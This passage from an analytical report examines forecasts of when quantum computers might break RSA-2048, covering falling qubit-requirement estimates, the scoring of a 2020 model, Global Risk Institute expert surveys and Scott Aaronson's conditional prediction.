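| 0.9 million to 100,000, February 2026 | 9-fold | 3.2 | 15 months | 9 months | 3.2 |
| 0.9 million to 22,593, October 2026 | 40-fold | 5.3 | 15 months | 17 months | 5.2 |

Each halving time covers the period from the 2012 estimate of a billion physical qubits to the start of the step. Gidney's 2025 estimate came about eight months behind the trend, so it was an ordinary step. The two 2026 estimates were well ahead of the trend, but they assume different hardware (long-range connections in the first, cat qubits in the second). Among the estimates that assume the same hardware, the one from 2019 departed most from the trend, but by less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

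The number of physical qubits required has been falling so fast that a sudden drop equal to ten years of progress is now almost impossible. At the recent pace, the number would halve eight times in ten years, a 256-fold cut. That would reduce Gidney's estimate to about 3,500 physical qubits for a calculation that uses 1,409 logical ones.

The February cut looks much bigger when measured against the growth of machines, since it equals nearly 12 years of growth at Google's pace from 2022 to 2024. It can reasonably be called a continuation of the trend in theory or a jump compared with progress in chips.

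### Scoring the 2020 forecast

Riedel scored the forecast in September 2024, in a comment on the blog of Aaronson. The model had predicted that the best machine of 2024 would score between 0.02 and 0.3 generalized logical qubits. Riedel gave Google's new chip about 0.03, which is consistent with the forecast, but added that this was perhaps not impressive after only four years and with such a wide range. (The comment also gives the range for breaking RSA-2048 as 2029–2060, while the paper has 2039–2058.)

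The score assumed a gate error rate of about 0.1%. An error rate of 0.2–0.3% fits Google's chip better, and with it the same formula gives about 0.01, which is below the range. But the model extrapolates size and accuracy separately, and combining IBM's 433-qubit chip of 2022 with an error rate of 0.1% gives 0.11, well inside the range. The forecast therefore did better for a combination of separate records than for machines that had been built.

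By late 2026 the gap had widened. An IBM chip with 156 qubits would score about 0.04 if all its gates had an error rate of 0.1%, compared with about 0.15 on the path to the forecast's median date for fault tolerance. The prediction that a score of 1 was unlikely before 2026 has held. But the best score has doubled only about every 2.6 years since 2019, and it would now have to double every 16 months to reach 1 by early 2033, the late end of the 90% range. Sevilla and Riedel called their assumptions optimistic, and so far the ones about hardware have been.

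The index may also understate recent progress because it doesn't count working error correction as progress. *Landscape of Quantum Computing in 2024* notes that its chart, which uses the same two measures, hardly changed in the year of Google's surface-code result.

The forecast was much less accurate about the requirement, because Gidney's estimate of slightly under 0.9 million physical qubits lowers the target on the index from 4,100 to about 226.

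The two errors partly cancel out. A machine that scores 0.04 is about 12.5 doublings away from the lower target. If each doubling took 20 months, as the forecast expected for the 2030s and 2040s, machines would reach that target in about 2048, close to the original median of 2050. At the actual pace since 2019, they would reach it in about 2060. A forecast can therefore seem on course even though the hardware is behind schedule and the target has moved much closer.

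### What the expert surveys show

Every year since 2019, the Global Risk Institute has surveyed experts on how likely a quantum computer is to break RSA-2048 within periods of 5 to 30 years. For each period, experts choose one of seven probability ranges, such as 30–70%, which is labelled "about 50%". Averaging the tops of the chosen ranges gives an optimistic estimate, and averaging the bottoms gives a pessimistic one.

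The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* (2023) put the optimistic estimate for the next ten years at 31%, up from 27% in 2022. That estimate rose to 34% in 2024 and 49% in the latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025). The pessimistic estimate rose from 19% to 28% between the last two surveys.

Part of this rise occurs because the ten-year period moves forward each year. In the 2024 survey, the pessimistic estimate was 19% for ten years and 39% for fifteen, an increase of about four percentage points a year. An expert whose dates never changed would therefore give a ten-year figure several points higher in each new survey. The rises in 2023 and 2024 were about that size. The Global Risk Institute likewise found that estimates for any particular calendar year stayed roughly the same from 2019 to 2024. The 2025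 rise was too large to explain this way, so the experts as a group did move their forecasts to earlier dates that year.

The experts surveyed may only have returned to an earlier view. Ivezic's review *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026) reports that the surveys of 2019–2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than the latest one does. The survey's organisers attribute the drop in 2022 and 2023 to a change of mood after the pandemic, when venture capital became scarcer and some research paused. In 2019, 22.7% of the experts thought a code-breaking machine was likely or highly likely by 2030. In 2025, six of 26 experts, or 23%, put the chance above 70% within ten years, or by about 2035. The share who thought the machine was likely within about a decade had hardly changed, but the date had moved back by about five years.

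These comparisons involve few people, and not always the same ones. The number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 32 and then 26. With 26 respondents, an expert who moves from the 5–30% range to the next one up adds 40 points to the total, or about 1.5 points to the average, so a 15-point rise would take about ten such moves. Ivezic's warning that two or three experts choosing a different range could change the average dramatically is therefore exaggerated for the 2025 result. A change in who answered could more easily explain such a rise, and none of the 26 was based in China.

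The experts also disagreed sharply, which the average doesn't show. In 2024, 15 of 32 experts put the ten-year chance below 5%, while ten put it at about 50% or higher. In 2025, only seven of 26 put it below 5%, and half put it at 50% or higher. Much of the change came from a drop in the number of strong sceptics.

The 2025 respondents cited Google's surface-code result, progress with neutral atoms (which one respondent called "truly spectacular"), and Gidney's theoretical estimate of under a million physical qubits. The high-rate designs of 2026 came out after the survey closed, so the next edition will be the first to show whether they changed respondents' views.

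An expert's forecast date doesn't show whether they expect steady or sudden progress. One respondent in 2024 thought there was almost no chance of breaking RSA-2048 within ten years, but wrote that progress "won't be linear" and could speed up very suddenly. Daniel Gottesman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, expected improvements in gate error rates to be slow and difficult, but thought that better error correction "just needs one great idea". As a group, the experts named hardware and error correction as the most likely sources of a surprise.

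Two 2026 forecasts from outside the survey, both about cryptocurrencies, differ by about two decades. Project Eleven's *The Quantum Threat to Blockchains* gives a central date of 2033, with scenarios from 2030 to 2042, while the hardware model in *Quantum Horizon* centres near 2052. Project Eleven sells protection against quantum attacks, which is a reason for some caution about its earlier date.

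Even the word "conservative" can mislead, because for someone protecting secrets, a conservative date would be an early one. A study for the German cybersecurity agency gave a conservative estimate of 16 years for a code-breaking machine. Bashiri and Bernstein (2025) tried to clarify what this meant in a mailing-list discussion, *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*. Bashiri, who co-wrote the study, said it meant that such a machine would exist by then "with high probability".

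### Aaronson's conditional forecast

Scott Aaronson, who has worked on quantum computing theory since the late 1990s, changed his outlook within about a year. In December 2023, he praised an experiment with logical qubits made from neutral atoms but wrote that there was clearly "a long way to go" (Aaronson, 2023, *Staggering toward quantum fault-tolerance*). The following April, Microsoft and Quantinuum announced logical gates with fewer errors than the physical ones. Aaronson then wrote in *And yet quantum computing continues to progress* that it would be a surprise if hundreds of fault-tolerant qubits were not possible within a decade, provided people really wanted them.

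His argument rested on the gate error rate. It was around 50% when he entered the field, later 10%, then about 0.5% in Google's 2019 experiment and 0.1% at best in 2024. He thought error correction would become practical at about 0.01%. On a logarithmic scale, the field had covered roughly three-quarters of the distance from 50% to 0.01%. He acknowledged that engineers would still have to keep that accuracy while building machines with millions of qubits.

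In September 2024, after Google's surface-code result, Aaronson wrote that if hardware kept improving as it had for the past year or two, he found it hard to see why useful fault-tolerant machines wouldn't exist within a decade. He stressed that the "if" was essential. In his talk *Quantum Computing: Between Hope and Hype*, given around the same time, he said he felt for the first time that the race to build such a machine was "actually underway".

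Riedel replied that a decade seemed too soon. The 2020 model predicted only about three logical qubits by 2034 at its very strict error rate, or perhaps a dozen or two at one error in ten billion operations. But Aaronson explained that he meant about 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a million, and Riedel agreed that this was probably more likely than not by 2034. They disagreed mainly about whether such a machine would be useful. Aaronson thought it could simulate an important model of electrons in materials, while another commenter cited a survey by Amazon's cloud business that gave a higher requirement.

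Two years later, the quality of qubits has improved at least as fast as Aaronson's condition requires, but their number has grown too slowly. If Helios's rate of improvement held for one more step in code distance, a logical qubit with fewer than one error in a million rounds would take 121 physical qubits. Storing 100 such logical qubits would take about 12,100 physical qubits, and Helios has 98 today. To get there by September 2034, Quantinuum would have to double its number of qubits every 13 months, about twice as fast as it has since 2024. With qubits like those on Google's 2024 chip, the same task would take about 146,000, and Google would have to double its number every nine months. High-rate codes could reduce both totals, so Aaronson's date could still prove right even if the number of physical qubits keeps growing slowly.
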